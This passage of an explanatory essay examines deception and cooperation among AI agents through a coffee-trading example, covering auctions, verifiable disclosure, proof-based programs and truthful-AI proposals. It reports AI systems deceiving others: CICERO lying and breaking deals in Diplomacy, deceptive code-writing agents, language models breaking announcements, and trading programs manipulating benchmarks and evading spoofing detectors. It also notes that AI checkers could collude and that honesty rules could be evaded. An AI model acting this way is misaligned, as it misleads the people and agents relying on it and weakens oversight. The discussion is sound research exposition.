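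Contracts and mediators worked much better because they remove the gain from defecting, but a self-interested agent can still try to turn a contract's terms to its own advantage. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% on the table's scale, above the level for full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

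The experiment also enforced every payment and recorded every action correctly. If Mara and Tomas agree that she will pay him for any damp coffee, someone still has to establish that the coffee was damp when it left the port. A contract can make lying unprofitable only where someone can check what happened, so step 5 applies here too.

### Rules that make the truth pay

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome, ideally by making honesty each person's best strategy. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows what Tomas gains if a shipment is worth 90 to him.

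| Tomas's bid | Highest rival bid is 70 | Highest rival bid is 80 | Highest rival bid is 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | −5 |

Tomas never does worse by bidding what the coffee is worth to him than by bidding any other amount, because his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays. If the winner had to pay his own bid, Tomas would gain nothing by bidding his true value of 90, so he would understate it.

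In some cases, a voting rule can also remove the reason to lie. Suppose three traders want the market to open at 6, 7 and 10 o'clock. If it opens at the average of their votes, the third trader can get 10 by voting for 17. He gains nothing by exaggerating if the rule is to take the middle vote, because the market opens at 7 whether he votes for 10 or 17. This works when each person has one favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it. Dafoe and colleagues call such cases "islands of possibility" among theorems showing that honesty and good outcomes can't always go together.

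One of these theorems concerns two people bargaining. Suppose Mara would sell for as little as 70 and Tomas would pay up to 90. A market authority asks for both figures and allows the trade if his is at least as high as hers. It then charges Tomas the figure Mara gave and pays Mara the figure Tomas gave. Neither can gain by lying alone, because neither person's price depends on the figure he or she gives. But if both are honest, Tomas pays 70 and Mara receives 90, so the authority loses 20. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade between such a buyer and seller without an outside subsidy.

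The authority's rule also lets the two profit by lying together. If Tomas claims that the coffee is worth 1,000 to him and Mara claims that she would give it away, he pays nothing, she receives 1,000, and they can share the money. Second-price auctions have a similar weakness, because bidders can keep the price down by agreeing beforehand to bid low. In such an auction, Mara could also bid 89 under another name and make Tomas pay 89.

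Hammond and colleagues cite a more hopeful result, the revelation principle, by which a truthful mechanism can achieve anything that a mechanism with strategic agents can. Suppose bidders in an ordinary auction would all bid a tenth less than their true values. The auctioneer can ask for the true values and subtract the tenth for them. This removes the lies, but the outcome is the same, including any trades that fail to happen.

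A second-price auction also reveals only what the coffee is worth to the buyers, so it gives Mara no reason to tell them about the damp sacks.

### Showing proof

Suppose coffee shipments are worth 100, 80, 60 or 40, all equally likely, and a free test lets a seller prove what hers is worth. If no seller showed a test, buyers would pay the average, 70, so sellers with shipments worth 100 or 80 would show theirs. Buyers would then pay only 50 for an untested shipment, so a seller whose coffee was worth 60 would show her test too. Buyers could then infer that any untested shipment was worth 40. Economists call this unravelling, and Hammond and colleagues see it as a reason to give AI agents ways to disclose and verify private information.

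This undermines step 5, since buyers no longer have to investigate. But it works only if the test is cheap and covers what buyers need to know. If a test costs 15, a seller whose coffee is worth 60 keeps only 45 by proving it, so she stays silent and accepts 50. And Mara's report that an inspector passed the coffee on Monday is true, but it leaves out Tuesday's rain.

A computer program can let others verify how it will act by showing them its source code. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate even in a single round, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But CliqueBot defects if there is even a harmless difference in the code, such as an extra space.

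*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if their search limits are high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, it says that if a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. So the proof exists, and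 both programs find it. With the payoffs given at the start, they get 1 each, while a program that defects against DupocBot gets 0. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar program, FairBot, as a proof of concept for a kind of transparency that people can't offer one another.

A deceiver could publish one program and run another, so a partner who reads the published program also needs trusted hardware or some other evidence of which program is running. Most agents reveal much less than their full code. Duclaux and colleagues note that a company may let others send questions to a model without showing them its internal workings. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. Such cooperation isn't always welcome, since two AI systems meant to check each other could use the same knowledge to collude.

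*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read such programs. The researchers showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. However, nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader.

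In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, after seeing the opponent's previous program. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote code meant to mislead, and their gains from it were moderate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated which kinds of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mixture. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their payoffs displaced both. So letting language models read each other's code doesn't reliably drive out deception.

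### Agents built to tell the truth

A designer could also try to build agents that don't lie even when lying would benefit them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for this. They distinguished an honest system, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, which says only what is true. They preferred to require truthfulness, partly because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes.

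Evans and colleagues also saw a loophole in requiring honesty. If false statements bring a reward, a system allowed to say only what it believes has an incentive to believe them. They call this "strategic delusion". Mara does much the same when she avoids looking closely at the sacks and then sincerely says they are fine.

No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues proposed a rule against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Adjudication bodies would judge challenged statements, and certification bodies would test whether whole systems were reliably truthful. Evans and colleagues thought that AI systems could meet higher standards than people, because they are easier to monitor and there is less reason to protect a right to lie. Their main worry was that political interests might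 capture the bodies that decide what is true and use them for censorship or propaganda.

A deceiver could respond by misleading with true statements, as the game character that relied on misdirection did. It could also stay silent or use an uncertified system. The proposal would therefore make step 3 false only for deception that needs a false statement.

In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, a program that played Diplomacy in ordinary language, and said it had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* examined transcripts of its games and found that CICERO had planned deceptions, broken deals and told outright lies. When a player asked where it had been, its answer implied that it had a girlfriend. CICERO's goal was still to win the game, and it betrayed its allies when they no longer helped it do so.

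By 2025, Evans and colleagues' proposal seems to have become more of a research aim than an enforceable rule. Hammond and colleagues list truthful AI as a direction for further work, including better training data, oversight of what systems say and lie detection, which they call "something of an open problem". In the 2026 games described earlier, language models still broke from none to nearly all of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. The standard could apply to the worst of these cases without anyone reading the agents' plans, since an agent that breaks 97% of its announcements ought to recognise that the next one is likely to be false.

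### Skills that also help a deceiver

Dafoe and colleagues point out a difficulty with training agents to communicate when motives are mixed. They must learn to send messages that others will take as honest and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones, but a deceiver needs the same skills. Mara is more convincing if she knows what an honest seller sounds like and what makes Tomas suspicious. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) similarly says that understanding what others think may help AI systems cooperate, but also deceive and manipulate.

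Dafoe and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that improvements in harmful skills tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train, while improvements in cooperation add up. But skills that cancel out can still leave someone worse off. In the inspection game, Mara gains nothing on average from being able to lie, yet Tomas loses 1 per shipment. The improvements may also be unequal, and the 2025 studies of language models suggested that deception was improving faster than detection.

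Their second reply is that some skills favour cooperation. An agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel that brings it no net benefit, so learning to use one should help more than it harms. This is a good argument if the receiver can tell whether the channel benefits it.

Suppose 70% of Mara's messages are true. Tomas still gains 10 from listening to a true message and loses 40 from listening to a false one, so he loses 5 on average each time he listens. But if he recognises only a third of the false messages and blames his other losses on bad luck, he thinks that 90% are true. He then expects to gain 5 each time, so he keeps listening.

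He could discover the problem without catching another lie by ignoring Mara on randomly chosen deals and comparing the results. But results vary so much from deal to deal that he would have to act on more than 80 messages before he could clearly tell an average loss of 5 from chance. If Mara saved her lies for one very large order, the comparison would come too late.

In some of the earlier experiments, most groups of robots kept approaching misleading lights, and language-model agents did much worse with a dishonest adviser than with none. The robots became less attracted to the lights over time, so receivers can learn to ignore misleading signals, though they may lose a lot first.

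Hammond and colleagues conclude that AI agents may have incentives to deceive each other, especially when they act for people with different interests. They add that differences in model size and training data may make this easier, and that deception between AI agents remains "under-explored". Their best evidence comes from simulated financial markets. In one study, a program trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions. Another study examined spoofing, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand. Spoofers could adapt to evade each improved detector, but the changes that hid their orders also made the orders less effective at misleading other traders.
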